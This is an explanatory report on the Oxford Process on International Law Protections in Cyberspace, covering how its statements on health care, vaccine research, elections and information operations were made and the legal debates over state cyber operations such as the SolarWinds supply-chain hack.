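# The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace

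## What the Oxford Process is, how it works and who signed

The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace is a project in which international lawyers try to agree on how existing law applies to particular kinds of cyber operation. A cyber operation is the use of computers or networks to intrude on, disrupt, damage or manipulate systems, data or people elsewhere. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), at the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, has hosted the project since May 2020. The project is best known for five Oxford Statements, which are short lists of legal protections that workshop participants agreed on and other international lawyers could then sign. The statements do not bind states, and they cover health care, Covid-19 vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware.

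### The problem in 2020

By 2020 governments broadly accepted that international law applies to cyber operations, but they did not agree on how. Most of the discussion took place in two United Nations bodies: the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small body of experts from selected states, and the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. The GGE broke down in June 2017 over a report that would have clarified how the law regulates cyberspace, as Henriksen recounts in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (2018). Both bodies adopted reports in 2021 but left much of the detail unsettled. Lopez Conte's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026) follows the OEWG's later discussions up to 2025. The talks have since moved to a new body, the Global Mechanism. Delegates took up international law again at its first substantive meeting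 in July 2026, according to the summaries in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

No general treaty governs cyber operations by states, so lawyers argue largely from customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires or permits it (*opinio juris*). States seldom admit to hacking one another, which leaves little open practice to study. Some governments have therefore published a national position, a statement of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. Only 37 states had done so by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). The legal weight of these documents is uncertain, and *New study reveals how national cyber positions can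 shape the future* (Maddern, 2026) reports on research that calls for governments to clarify it.

A deeper disagreement is over whether existing customary rules apply to cyber activity at all. Israel's Deputy Attorney General has argued that lawyers cannot presume they do. They must first check that the practice behind a rule closely resembles the cyber activity in question, and that states did not have only land, sea or air in mind when they accepted the rule. Akande, Coco and Dias, three members of the Oxford team, replied in a January 2021 blog post, which ELAC later reprinted in *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* (2022), a compendium of the project's work. Their best example comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other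 states. In 2015 the GGE included nearly the same sentence in a list of "voluntary, non-binding" norms. Akande, Coco and Dias argue that the duty was already binding and remained so despite that label.

The Oxford Process rests on ELAC's position that existing law applies to information technology by default, with no need for new treaties or for proof of practice specific to cyberspace. A government that shares the Israeli view would want more evidence before accepting parts of the Statements.

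### The legal rules in play

Suppose a state's intelligence service encrypts a foreign hospital's patient records. Few international lawyers would defend this, but several rules could explain why it is unlawful, and each has its own conditions.

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as running its health service, so a lawyer who relies on the rule has to show coercion. Other lawyers treat sovereignty as a rule in itself, which would mean that an intrusion can breach international law even without coercion, but this view is disputed. The French defence ministry took a broad version of it in 2019, when it classed any cyberattack by a foreign state on French digital systems as a violation of sovereignty. International humanitarian law gives hospitals strong protection but applies only once there is an armed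 conflict. Human rights law protects the patients' life and health, but a state owes these duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction, and the patients here live outside it.

These rules can all forbid an attack, but international law also contains positive obligations, which are duties to act, for example to protect people or prevent harm. They matter most when the attackers are criminals rather than spies. If a gang attacks the hospital from abroad, the government of the country where the gang works may be held responsible for failing to act. Under due diligence, a standard of reasonable care, this depends on whether the government knew or should have known of the operation, and whether it took the steps that were feasible. In a background paper for the Process, Coco and Dias describe due diligence as a standard found in a "patchwork" of separate duties, each with its own trigger,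 and argue that these duties already apply in cyberspace whether or not a single general principle exists.

A state that has suffered a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply. For instance, it might suspend a treaty obligation it owes the wrongdoer. Countermeasures are lawful only in response to a prior breach, so the victim's lawyers must be able to identify one.

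### Who runs the Process and who pays for it

The Process's conveners are Professors Dapo Akande of Oxford, who co-founded and co-directs ELAC, and Duncan B. Hollis of Temple University. A small core team has worked with them on the law and the events. It includes Antonio Coco of the University of Essex; Talita Dias, Priya Urs and Tsvetelina van Benthem of Oxford; and Harold Hongju Koh of Yale, who was Legal Adviser to the US State Department from 2009 to 2013. James O'Brien and Nikhil Sud of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group belonged to the team in 2020 and 2021.

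Microsoft and the Government of Japan fund ELAC's work on international law and cyber operations, and they jointly sponsored the first workshop. In its report on a later workshop, on vaccine research, ELAC names only Microsoft as sponsor, but the organisers also credit Japan in their blog post on the event. On its website, ELAC mentions only Microsoft as its partner, both in *Behind the scenes* and on the project's home page.

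This funding raises a fair question about independence. Microsoft sells products that state hackers attack, and it stands to gain from a reading of the law that restrains states and obliges them to police their own territory. Japan is a party to the debate among governments, and Tomohiro Mikanagi, an official in its foreign ministry, was unusually close to the work. He opened the first workshop with Akande, wrote a background paper arguing for a duty of due diligence, and signed all five Statements. He noted in the paper that it did not represent his government's position.

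ELAC calls the Process a neutral initiative and prints a disclaimer at the front of the Compendium that the views in the papers "do not necessarily reflect those of the sponsors". This mainly distances the sponsors from the authors' opinions. It doesn't show whether the sponsors had a say in the topics, guest lists or drafts. The signatures are a better safeguard against sponsor influence, since more than a hundred lawyers signed each text, most of them with no visible tie to either sponsor. But they protect the wording more than the choice of subjects, which the organisers made before anyone signed.

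### How a Statement comes about

ELAC says that for each Statement it convenes a workshop, the participants reach a consensus through discussion, and the organisers put that consensus into a brief text and publish it.

The preparation usually includes background papers, in which members of the team or outside specialists set out the relevant rules. At the workshop, technical and policy experts explain to the lawyers what the operations look like and what damage they do. At the vaccine workshop on 31 July 2020, for example, Graham Ingram, Oxford's chief information security officer, said that secrecy had been a lesser concern for the university's vaccine researchers, who always meant to share their results. They worried more about damage to the integrity of the trial data, which might have delayed approval of the vaccine. The participants also heard that even entry into the network could put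 a trial at risk, whereas many international lawyers had assumed that an intruder who only looks at data cannot corrupt it. The Statement that followed treats the costs of repair, shutdown and prevention as harm that can make an operation unlawful.

After the workshop, the organisers revise the draft in response to participants' comments. They first invite the participants and those who signed earlier Statements to sign it. Then they publish it on three legal blogs, *EJIL:Talk!*, *Opinio Juris* and *Just Security*, and invite other international lawyers to add their names by email. A separate workshop report records disagreements. The organisers also held workshops on due diligence, on IT supply chains and on countermeasures, which led to reports but not Statements.

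The time from workshop to Statement has varied. The health-care Statement came out two days after its workshop ended, in time for an informal meeting of Security Council members on 22 May 2020, while the ransomware Statement took eleven weeks.

ELAC mentions no vote or consensus threshold in its description of this procedure. A lawyer who disagrees with a text can decline to sign it. The published lists therefore show how many lawyers supported a text, but not how many read it and chose not to sign.

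### Four features of the method

ELAC singles out four features of its approach: consensus, a focus on particular objects or methods, urgent problems, and positive obligations.

Consensus here means agreement on results without agreement on reasons. Hollis told Temple Law, his own faculty, that lawyers who were asked what was protected gave much the same answer ("You can't hack hospitals") and disagreed only about the reasons. The organisers therefore stopped asking for reasons. At the first workshop, some participants relied on non-intervention and others on sovereignty, humanitarian law or human rights, but all could accept the same sentence. ELAC calls such points of agreement "low-hanging fruit".

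Leaving out the reason for a prohibition is a sensible way to get a hundred lawyers to sign, but it also leaves the prohibition's limits unclear, because they depend on the reason. An intruder who secretly copies a hospital's patient files may break the law if hacking the hospital is prohibited as a violation of sovereignty, but may not if it is prohibited as coercion. A government therefore cannot use the text to settle a case at the edge of what the signatories agreed on.

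Participants begin either with something that needs protection, such as health care, vaccine research or elections, or with a method of attack, such as information operations or ransomware. The organisers take these subjects from current events, such as the attacks on hospitals during the pandemic, which is also why they invite technical experts.

Most earlier work on cyber operations had concentrated on prohibitions, above all those on the use of force and on intervention. The team wanted to correct this imbalance by stressing positive obligations. All five Oxford Statements also set out what states must do to prevent, stop or mitigate harm, drawing heavily on human rights law. Some provisions also apply to individuals who commit international crimes and to armed groups that are parties to a conflict.

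The obvious comparison is the Tallinn Manual, in which experts invited by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia restated the law on cyber operations as numbered rules with commentary. Its second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), contains 154 rules. It defines concepts such as sovereignty and intervention in general terms and notes where the experts disagreed. A legal adviser dealing with an attack on a hospital has to find the relevant rules and combine them. The Oxford Statement on health care covers this case in seven short points, but gives little of the reasoning needed to extend them to other cases.

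The two projects share people. Michael Schmitt directed the Tallinn project and Liis Vihul managed Tallinn 2.0 at the NATO centre, according to the author note in a paper they wrote together. Both signed every Oxford Statement, and Schmitt wrote a background paper for the workshop on elections.

### The Statements and their signatories

| Oxford Statement | Workshop | Published | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
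| Health-care sector | 18–19 May 2020 | 21 May 2020 | 150 |
| Covid-19 vaccine research | 31 July 2020 | 11 August 2020 | 106 |
| Foreign electoral interference | October 2020 | 28 October 2020 | 173 |
| Information operations | 13 April 2021 | 2 June 2021 | 121 |
| Ransomware | 20 July 2021 | 4 October 2021 | 122 |

The signatory numbers come from ELAC's Compendium. Other counts differ because the statements stayed open for signature. For the health-care Statement, the Oxford Faculty of Law reported more than 120 names in June 2020, in *International lawyers*, the organisers reported more than 130 in August, and the Compendium lists 150. The five totals add up to 672 signatures, but from far fewer people, since many lawyers signed several of the statements.

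Most signatories are academics. The others include Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice; Richard Goldstone, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court; and Benjamin Ferencz, who prosecuted Nazi war criminals at Nuremberg. Two former State Department Legal Advisers also signed: Koh and Brian Egan, who held the post in 2016–17. Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), signed the health-care Statement, and Lucía Solano, legal adviser at Colombia's mission to the United Nations, signed the one on ransomware.

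All the signatories signed as individuals. ELAC notes above the names on the health-care and vaccine Statements that it gives affiliations "for identification purposes only". Mikanagi's signature does not commit Japan, Gisel's does not commit the ICRC, and no state is a party to any Statement. In law, the texts count as the opinion of scholars and practitioners, which courts may consult to establish what a rule is.

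ELAC stresses that its signatories come from all continents, which is roughly true, but some continents have few. About half of the 150 people who signed the health-care Statement worked in the United States or Britain. Ten worked in Asia (not counting three in Israel), six in Latin America and three in Africa. Eight worked at the University of Essex, where Coco teaches.

The later lists look similar. Oleg Gushchyn of Kyiv's Taras Shevchenko National University signed all five Statements. Several members of the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal advisory body of the Organization of American States on which Hollis also sat, joined from the second Statement onwards. Zhixiong Huang of Wuhan University signed the first, but no scholar from a university in mainland China signed the other four, and nobody on any list gave a Russian affiliation. The only African universities and courts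 listed as affiliations are South African, and the vaccine Statement lists none. A lawyer's workplace does not always show where they come from or whom they speak for. Mohamed Helal, a member of the African Union Commission on International Law, signed as a professor at Ohio State University.

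## The statements on hospitals, vaccine research and elections

### Seven points on health care

When the lawyers met online on 18 and 19 May 2020, cyberattacks on hospitals were already disrupting the response to Covid-19. On 13 March, an attack on a major hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, had forced staff to postpone urgent operations, send new emergency patients elsewhere and delay coronavirus tests by several days. The CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss non-profit, counted 447 operations against the health sectors of 40 countries between 2020 and 2022 (cited in Urs, Dias and colleagues, *The International Law Protections against Cyber Operations Targeting the Healthcare Sector*, 2023).

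The organisers explained in their launch post, Just Security's *Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations* (2020), that the first Statement was not meant to cover all the applicable law. Point 1 affirms that international law applies to states' cyber operations, including those against health care. Point 2, the main prohibition, says that states may not conduct cyber operations that have "serious adverse consequences for essential medical services in other States". The signatories did not define "serious" or "essential". Three ICRC lawyers, Kubo Mačák, Laurent Gisel and Tilman Rodenhäuser, had noticed the problem with "essential" in their background paper for the workshop. They had little doubt that a Covid-19 testing centre was essential during the pandemic, but left open which other services were.

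Under point 3, a state must respect and ensure the rights to life and health of everyone within its jurisdiction, which includes protecting them from hackers. This duty falls mainly on the government of the country where the hospital is. The point does not address the harder question of whether an attacking state has any duty to patients abroad.

Point 4 covers operations that start on a state's territory, whoever conducts them. If the state knows or should know that such an operation will have adverse consequences for health-care facilities abroad, it must take all feasible measures to stop it and limit the damage. Point 4 omits the word "serious", and its duty is broader than the equivalent rule in the Tallinn Manual, which covers only operations that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences. Schmitt, who directed the Manual, also signed the Oxford statement.

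Point 5 restates humanitarian law. Parties to an armed conflict must not disrupt medical facilities through cyber operations, must take feasible precautions against incidental harm, and must help the facilities to function. Mačák told the workshop that he could hardly imagine a lawful cyber operation against a medical facility in wartime. Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland said that the law is thought to protect data belonging to medical units but may not cover records that a health service stores centrally or that several providers share.

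According to point 6, cyber operations against medical facilities are international crimes if they fulfil the elements of those crimes. This is true of any conduct and leaves open whether a cyber operation can fulfil them. The ICRC lawyers thought that someone could conceivably use cyber means to commit the war crime of attacking a medical facility under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. In December 2025 the court's prosecutor published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. It guides the prosecutor's office but does not bind the judges, who would still have to decide whether disabling a hospital's computers counts as an attack. Point 7 preserves any other rules that protect against harmful cyber operations.

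### One attack, several legal routes

The lawyers at the workshop disagreed about cases like this one. In peacetime, intelligence officers of State A disable the network of a public hospital in State B. The hospital cancels operations and diverts ambulances for a week. Nobody dies, and State A demands nothing.

The officers work for an organ of State A, so their conduct is legally State A's. State B's lawyers must still identify a rule that State A has broken, and humanitarian law does not apply because there is no armed conflict.

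They might invoke the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force. According to the ICRC lawyers, academic commentators agree that it covers a state's cyber operation that directly kills people abroad, for example by shutting down ventilators. Nobody died in State B, so this argument probably fails. Even a death might not be enough. In Düsseldorf, a patient died after a cyberattack forced a transfer to another hospital, and Urs and colleagues spend much of their chapter on force discussing how direct and foreseeable the link between an operation and a death must be.

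Non-intervention is more promising, since running a health service is clearly a state's own affair, but the intervention must also be coercive, and participants disagreed about what that means. Some took coercion to mean forcing a state to do something or to refrain from it, so on their view State A, which demanded nothing, has not intervened. Others argued that depriving a state of control over such a matter is enough, as when a government can no longer run its health system. Their critics replied that this would turn almost any interference with a state's powers into coercion. Some also doubted that state practice supports a finding of coercion where no force is used.

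Several participants thought the wider definition of coercion was a way to avoid admitting that sovereignty is a rule of its own. If it is, State B need not prove coercion, only that the intrusion was grave enough or of the right kind. Schmitt's background paper for the later workshop on elections distinguishes two kinds of violation. One is damage on the state's territory. Lawyers broadly agree that damage includes a relatively permanent loss of function in computer systems, but they disagree about a temporary loss, such as State B's week without a network. The other is interference with an inherently governmental function, which requires no damage. Mikanagi and Mačák argued in a 2020 article that prompt patient care is a critical government service, an argument that would help State B.

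Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, a case study from the NATO centre behind the Tallinn Manual, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands expressly endorse the Manual's test, while France sets a lower threshold. Britain denies that there is a sovereignty rule for cyber operations, but its Attorney General said in 2018 that the prohibition of intervention may cover the targeting of essential medical services. Both France and Britain could therefore call the attack on State B's hospital unlawful, France as a violation of sovereignty and Britain as a prohibited intervention.

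Human rights law is the least certain route, because the patients are outside State A's territory. On a narrow view, State A owes them duties only if it controls the territory they are in or has physical control over them. On a broader view, it owes them duties whenever its conduct can restrict their enjoyment of a right. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, extended the right to life to people abroad whom a state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The participants agreed that the main obstacle to this route was applying human rights law beyond a state's borders. Marko Milanovic of the University of Nottingham told the October workshop that the broader view had not yet prevailed but inevitably would.

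### The missing legal basis

Point 2 does not give State B the rule it is looking for, because it describes the operation as prohibited without identifying an obligation that the operation breaches. Schmitt explains in his paper that a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. State B therefore could not base a court case or countermeasures on point 2.

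The organisers reply that agreement on what is prohibited is useful in itself. Closing the May workshop, Koh said lawyers largely agreed that international law requires responsible behaviour and split into "silos" only over the source and content of the rule. He wanted to get past the silos and build on the agreement. Douglas Guilfoyle of UNSW Canberra, who signed the elections Statement, said in UNSW's *Ask an Expert* (2020) that governments can draw on such a text when they condemn unlawful interference.

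This reply works better in diplomacy than in court. A foreign minister can call an attack on a hospital unlawful without choosing between sovereignty and non-intervention, and other governments can agree for their own reasons. In court, State B's lawyers could plead several rules in the alternative, but they would have to show that at least one applied to the facts, and the Statement contains no argument for that.

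Members of the Oxford team later supplied some of the missing reasoning. The 2023 report by Urs and colleagues, funded by the Japanese government, has separate chapters on force, intervention, sovereignty and human rights. ELAC notes in its summary that an operation that does not clearly breach some of these rules may still breach others. Urs then took up the rule that had most divided the May workshop in *Cross-Border Cyber Operations Targeting Healthcare as Unlawful Intervention* (2024). She finds the existing doctrine unclear, proposes her own reading of its requirements and applies it to different kinds of operation. She concludes that operations that disrupt health care could be unlawful intervention, which supports State B, but that data breaches and information operations are less likely to qualify.

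The choice of rule matters most for data theft. In 2017–18 hackers stole the personal details of nearly 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a health-care company in Singapore, and repeatedly targeted the prime minister's records. If a state did this in France, the French government would call it a violation of sovereignty. On Urs's account it would probably not be intervention. Point 2 does not settle the matter, because it is unclear whether stealing records has serious consequences for a medical service that keeps running.

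### Attacks by private hackers

If the attackers in State A were a private group, their conduct would not normally count as State A's own. State B would have to argue that State A failed to stop them, which is the subject of point 4. In their background paper, Coco and Dias trace this kind of duty to four sources:

- **The Corfu Channel principle.** This is the 1949 rule on the use of a state's territory against other states.
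- **The no-harm principle.** A state must try to prevent significant harm across its borders, even from lawful activities. The principle goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, about fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States.
- **Human rights law.** A state must protect people within its jurisdiction from harm by others.
- **Humanitarian law.** States must use their influence to make others respect the law of armed conflict, and parties to a conflict must protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by separating military from civilian networks.

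How much a state must do under these duties depends partly on its means, but a poor state cannot simply plead incapacity. Coco and Dias hold that every state must have the minimum laws and institutions needed for due diligence.

Each part of this "patchwork" has a weakness. Participants found the Corfu Channel judgment's phrase "acts contrary to the rights of other States" obscure, and it is especially hard to apply to private hackers, who are not themselves obliged to respect State B's sovereignty. The no-harm principle avoids this problem because it covers lawful and unlawful acts by anyone, and Heike Krieger of the Freie Universität Berlin preferred it for that reason. But Mikanagi pointed out that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted articles on the principle in 2001, seemed to have only environmental harm in mind.

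Mikanagi doubted that states would accept a broad duty to prevent serious cyberattacks from their territory, so his paper proposes two core duties. First, a state would have to take measures against cyber activities that cause serious damage to critical infrastructure or serious violations of human rights abroad. How much it had to do would depend on the gravity of the risk and its influence over the likely perpetrators, a test he takes from the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. Second, it would have to investigate serious risks it learned of and notify the states under threat. He cites the International Health Regulations as a model. They require governments to report certain health emergencies to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them, though he accepts that this deadline is not customary law.

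His version of the duty to prevent is narrower than point 4, which covers any adverse consequences for health-care facilities. His duty to notify goes further than the Statement, which contains no such duty. Some participants feared that a duty to notify would force states to reveal what their intelligence services can detect. Others asked whether a state must look for threats before it knows of any, and how such monitoring would affect privacy. The Statement's phrase "should be aware" leaves the first question open, and some governments deny that any binding duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace.

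### Vaccine research and the idea of harm

In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian intelligence services of trying to steal Covid-19 vaccine research. Theft of this kind is hard to bring under the first Statement, because the laboratory keeps its data and can carry on working. But participants in the July workshop heard that an intrusion alone can put a trial at risk, because the intruder may alter or corrupt files while entering or leaving the system, even by accident. In a phase III trial, the large final test of a vaccine, researchers depend on those files to show that the vaccine works, so the trial may fail if they can no longer trust the data.

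Some participants wanted to go further and declare legal "no-fly zones", where any cyber operation would be unlawful whatever its purpose or effect. Others suggested that careful espionage might speed up vaccine development, and that the law should concentrate on whether data remain accurate and available. Their opponents answered that an intruder has to get past some form of protection and can cause damage in doing so. Douglas Wilson, a senior lawyer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ who spoke in a personal capacity, suggested treating operations as unlawful where they disrupt or destroy.

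ELAC's *The Second Oxford Statement on International Law Protections of the Healthcare Sector*, which followed, is closest to Wilson's suggestion but defines harm broadly. Point 2 prohibits state operations with "significant adverse or harmful consequences" for any stage of work on a Covid-19 vaccine, from the laboratory to delivery. These consequences include damage to research data and significant costs of repair, shutdown or prevention. A laboratory that finds an intruder and takes its systems offline for a week to check them may therefore have suffered such consequences, even if the intruder changed nothing.

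In its introduction to the Compendium, ELAC goes further and claims that the Statement identified penetration of vaccine research systems "as harmful in itself". The preamble does warn that "seemingly minor intrusions" can do damage, but point 2 requires significant consequences. Point 2 would arguably not cover a spy who copies a file unnoticed and causes no costs.

The signatories did not explain why they replaced "serious" with "significant". The change lowers the threshold, at least if "significant" has the same meaning as in the International Law Commission's work on transboundary harm, where significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious.

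Most of the other points adapt the first Statement to vaccines. Point 1 counts vaccine laboratories, factories and their data as part of the health-care sector, and point 3 gives them the same wartime protection as medical facilities. Point 4 affirms that international law also protects vaccine work comprehensively in peacetime. Point 5 requires states to take feasible measures against malicious operations from their territory, and point 6 requires them to protect vaccine work for people within their jurisdiction. Point 7 concerns vaccine supply rather than cyber operations. During a pandemic, states must ensure that vaccines are made and distributed fairly and affordably, and must cooperate to help other countries get them.

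### Elections

The third workshop, on 20 October 2020, brought together more than 70 lawyers, diplomats, computer scientists and industry representatives. The organisers published the Statement eight days later, less than a week before the US presidential election.

Point 1 defines electoral processes broadly. They include referendums and cover balloting, verifying the results, and informing voters about the candidates and how to vote. Point 2 requires states to refrain from conducting, authorising or endorsing cyber operations that have adverse consequences for another state's electoral processes. They must not interfere with balloting or the verification of results, hinder voters from taking part or obtaining accurate information, undermine public confidence in the integrity of the process, or violate rights such as privacy and free expression.

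Point 3 forbids a state from assisting an operation it knows will probably have such consequences. Point 4 requires a state to take feasible measures against operations from its territory, which may include prosecuting those responsible and cooperating with the state under attack. Point 5 also requires a state to protect its own elections from interference by other states, for instance with legislation, backup systems and timely public information. Any limits the state places on human rights must be necessary and proportionate. Point 6 leaves other rules unaffected.

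The thresholds changed from one Statement to the next:

| | Health care | Vaccine research | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited state operations | Those with "serious adverse consequences" | Those with "significant adverse or harmful consequences" | Those with "adverse consequences" |
| Operations from its territory that a state must act against | Those that "will produce adverse consequences" | Malicious operations against vaccine data or technologies | Those that "may have adverse consequences" |

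Participants who discussed the draft elections statement warned that the word "adverse" could cover both too much and too little. The final text keeps the word and explains it with examples, such as intrusions that cast doubt on voter registers.

In his background paper, Schmitt separates operations that affect a state's ability to hold an election from those that target voters' attitudes. A foreign state that changes the vote count or disables voting machines coerces its victim, because it suppresses the voters' choice. It can also coerce by keeping people from voting. In 2016, posts on Twitter told Americans that they could vote for Hillary Clinton by text message, and anyone who relied on this cast no vote. Schmitt would also treat such operations as violations of sovereignty, because conducting elections is an inherently governmental function, and interference with such a function can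 violate sovereignty without being coercive.

Schmitt finds the law much less clear on attempts to change voters' minds. A foreign government may openly argue for a candidate, as governments often do. Whether a covert campaign becomes coercive depends, he suggests, on factors such as its scale, effects and timing, whether its content is true, and whether it exploits ethnic or religious divisions. A fabricated video of a candidate confessing to a crime, released just before election day, is a fairly strong case of coercion. The release of emails that Russian hackers stole from Clinton's side in 2016 is a harder case. The emails were genuine, but the hackers hid Russia's role and left the campaign little time to respond. Schmitt proposes a presumption that spreading true and complete information is lawful, which a victim state could rebut in extreme cases.

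The Statement does not keep to this distinction. Interfering with balloting clearly goes beyond persuasion, but persuasion alone can undermine public confidence. Suppose a foreign intelligence service hacks an electoral commission and publishes complete and authentic proof that officials rigged the count. Under the wording of point 2, the operation is unlawful because it damages confidence in the election. Schmitt's presumption would protect the publication, though perhaps not the hack. He also argues that a foreign state does not intervene unlawfully when it gives people secure means of communication because their own government is suppressing political speech during an election. The Statement makes no exception for either case.

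## Supply chains, information operations and ransomware

After the Statement on elections, the organisers moved from protecting particular objects to limiting methods that attackers could use against almost any target. Before this change, they held a workshop on IT supply chains, the networks of suppliers whose software and hardware other organisations depend on. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict counts supply chains among the protected objects, but Gary Corn of American University told the workshop that a supply-chain attack is a methodology. Both descriptions fit, because an attacker who corrupts a supplier's product harms the supplier and gains a way into its customers' systems.

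### SolarWinds

The workshop, on 16 March 2021, was a response to an attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program helps organisations manage their networks. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, explained the attack to the lawyers. The intruders probably entered the company's network by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They waited until SolarWinds was preparing an update to Orion, then inserted malware as the company assembled the finished program. The malware was hard to detect because it was not in the stored source code. SolarWinds then signed the update with its digital certificate, which customers rely on as proof that software is genuine.

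About 18,000 customers received the malware. After a dormant period, it contacted the attackers' server and gave them access to the customer's network, where they looked for administrators' passwords, stole data and closed the original back door to cover their tracks. They did this to far fewer than 18,000 organisations, and the head of FireEye, the security company that discovered the intrusion, thought about 50 were seriously affected. US investigators linked the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

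As far as anyone knew, the SolarWinds attackers had only copied data. That looked like espionage, which many states practise and few call illegal. Some early commentators concluded that the operation was "just espionage" and that international law did not regulate it. If they were right, the United States could not lawfully respond with countermeasures, which require a prior breach of international law.

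### Does the law permit spying?

Naomi Hart, a barrister with a doctorate on the subject, looked for a customary rule permitting or prohibiting espionage and found neither. States spy in secret, and their public reactions are hard to interpret. When Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, France's foreign minister called it "completely unacceptable" and Luxembourg's called it "disgusting", but neither said it was illegal, as Brazil and Mexico did. Hart concludes that states may spy because nothing forbids it, but that they have no right to spy that would excuse breaking another rule. For example, a state that bugs an embassy still violates diplomatic law.

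Asaf Lubin of Indiana University argues that states do have such a right because they need intelligence to keep the peace in a world with no central authority to warn them of threats. He would limit the right through general principles such as necessity and proportionality. He compares SolarWinds with two older operations. In one, American and German intelligence controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption equipment, and rigged its products. Lubin thinks this operation may be more legitimate than SolarWinds because the agencies could choose which customers received the rigged products. He finds a closer parallel in the sham hepatitis B vaccination project that the CIA used to collect DNA near Osama bin Laden's hiding place. That project damaged trust in vaccines in Pakistan, much as SolarWinds damaged trust in software updates.

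Lubin's test identifies the unusual feature of SolarWinds, how indiscriminately the malware spread. But the test would bind states only if they accepted these principles as legal limits on spying, and he admits that international lawyers may find the framework novel.

Russell Buchan of the University of Sheffield thinks existing law already prohibits operations like SolarWinds. A state violates another's sovereignty if it sends an agent across the border to steal files, and he sees no reason to treat theft through a network differently. In his view, any unauthorised entry into a computer system on another state's territory is a breach, regardless of who owns the system or whether the intruder damages it. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts required at least a loss of functionality, but Orion never stopped working. Schmitt had suggested that the victims' need to replace infected systems could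 count as damage. Buchan replies that almost every hack requires some repair, so Schmitt's test would in effect prohibit nearly all of them.

Buchan's rule is clear, but governments are too divided over sovereignty for it to be generally accepted. Kristen Eichensehr of the University of Virginia suggested that lawyers might achieve more by trying to stop only disruptive intrusions rather than all of them. Buchan also acknowledges a gap in the rule. If hackers steal a government's files from a server in another country, the rule treats this as a violation of the sovereignty of the country where the server is located, but not of the country whose government owns the files.

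Coco, Dias and van Benthem set the espionage question aside and ask whether the method or its consequences broke other rules. They mostly leave the answers open. For example, the attack arguably forced a policy choice on the United States, because the Biden administration then asked Congress for about $10 billion to repair the breach and improve the country's cyber defences. But this amounts to intervention only if a state can coerce another without intending to, which most of the Tallinn experts denied. They also point to victims the debate had neglected, such as Kent State University and hospitals in California. If the intruders read students' or patients' records, they may have violated the right to privacy, provided that human rights law applies across borders.

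Hollis and van Benthem added another argument in a blog post two weeks after the workshop. The UN Charter prohibits the threat of force as well as its use, and an intruder with a back door can often both read a system's data and disable the system. A back door in a water plant might therefore count as a threat even if the intruder has so far only copied data. They do not claim this about SolarWinds, since nothing suggested that force would follow. They also have to explain how an intruder trying to stay hidden can threaten anyone.

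### A report but no Statement

The participants broadly agreed that calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful, because its means, methods or effects can still break a rule of international law. They also agreed that supply chain attacks are a special problem, because their effects are indiscriminate and undermine trust in systems that the internet depends on.

Participants did not agree on which rule, if any, the SolarWinds hack had broken. Some thought contaminating a whole supply chain might be an unlawful method, just as a party to a war may not use every means against a lawful target. Others thought the law would have to change. Participants also disagreed over whether spying for commercial gain is unlawful. Burt wanted the strictest rule, under which corrupting a supplier's update process would be a violation in itself, at least if the supplier has customers abroad. His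 employer, which sponsored the workshop, is such a supplier. The agreed points do not include his proposal or any other specific prohibition.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) included the workshop report, the background papers and the blog post in its 2022 Compendium, but no Statement on supply chains. It gives no reason for this in the report. In December 2025, ELAC's page on the Process still gave the number of Statements as five.

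### The Statement on information operations

The next workshop, a month later, led to ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* on information operations. The statement defines these as "any coordinated or individual deployment of digital resources for cognitive purposes", that is, to change or reinforce what an audience thinks or does. This covers troll farms, vaccination campaigns and shoe advertisements, so the definition alone does not determine whether an operation is lawful.

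Facebook used a narrower definition based on deception. Olga Belogolova, who worked on the company's policy against influence operations, told the workshop that her colleagues focused less on the content of posts than on the behaviour of the people behind them. Troll farm staff, for example, may work in shifts, share equipment and post the same material from fake accounts. A company can delete accounts for such behaviour, but a legal case against a state requires showing that the state has broken a rule.

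Under point 2, states must refrain from information operations that would violate sovereignty or the rule of non-intervention, but the signatories do not explain when an operation would do so. Point 3 is more definite. States must not engage in, support or allow propaganda for war, or advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, and they must prohibit both by law. This follows Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

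Point 4 forbids states from conducting or supporting other operations that violate the rights of people within their jurisdiction, such as the rights to life, health and political participation. Point 5 requires them to protect those people from operations by other states and private actors.

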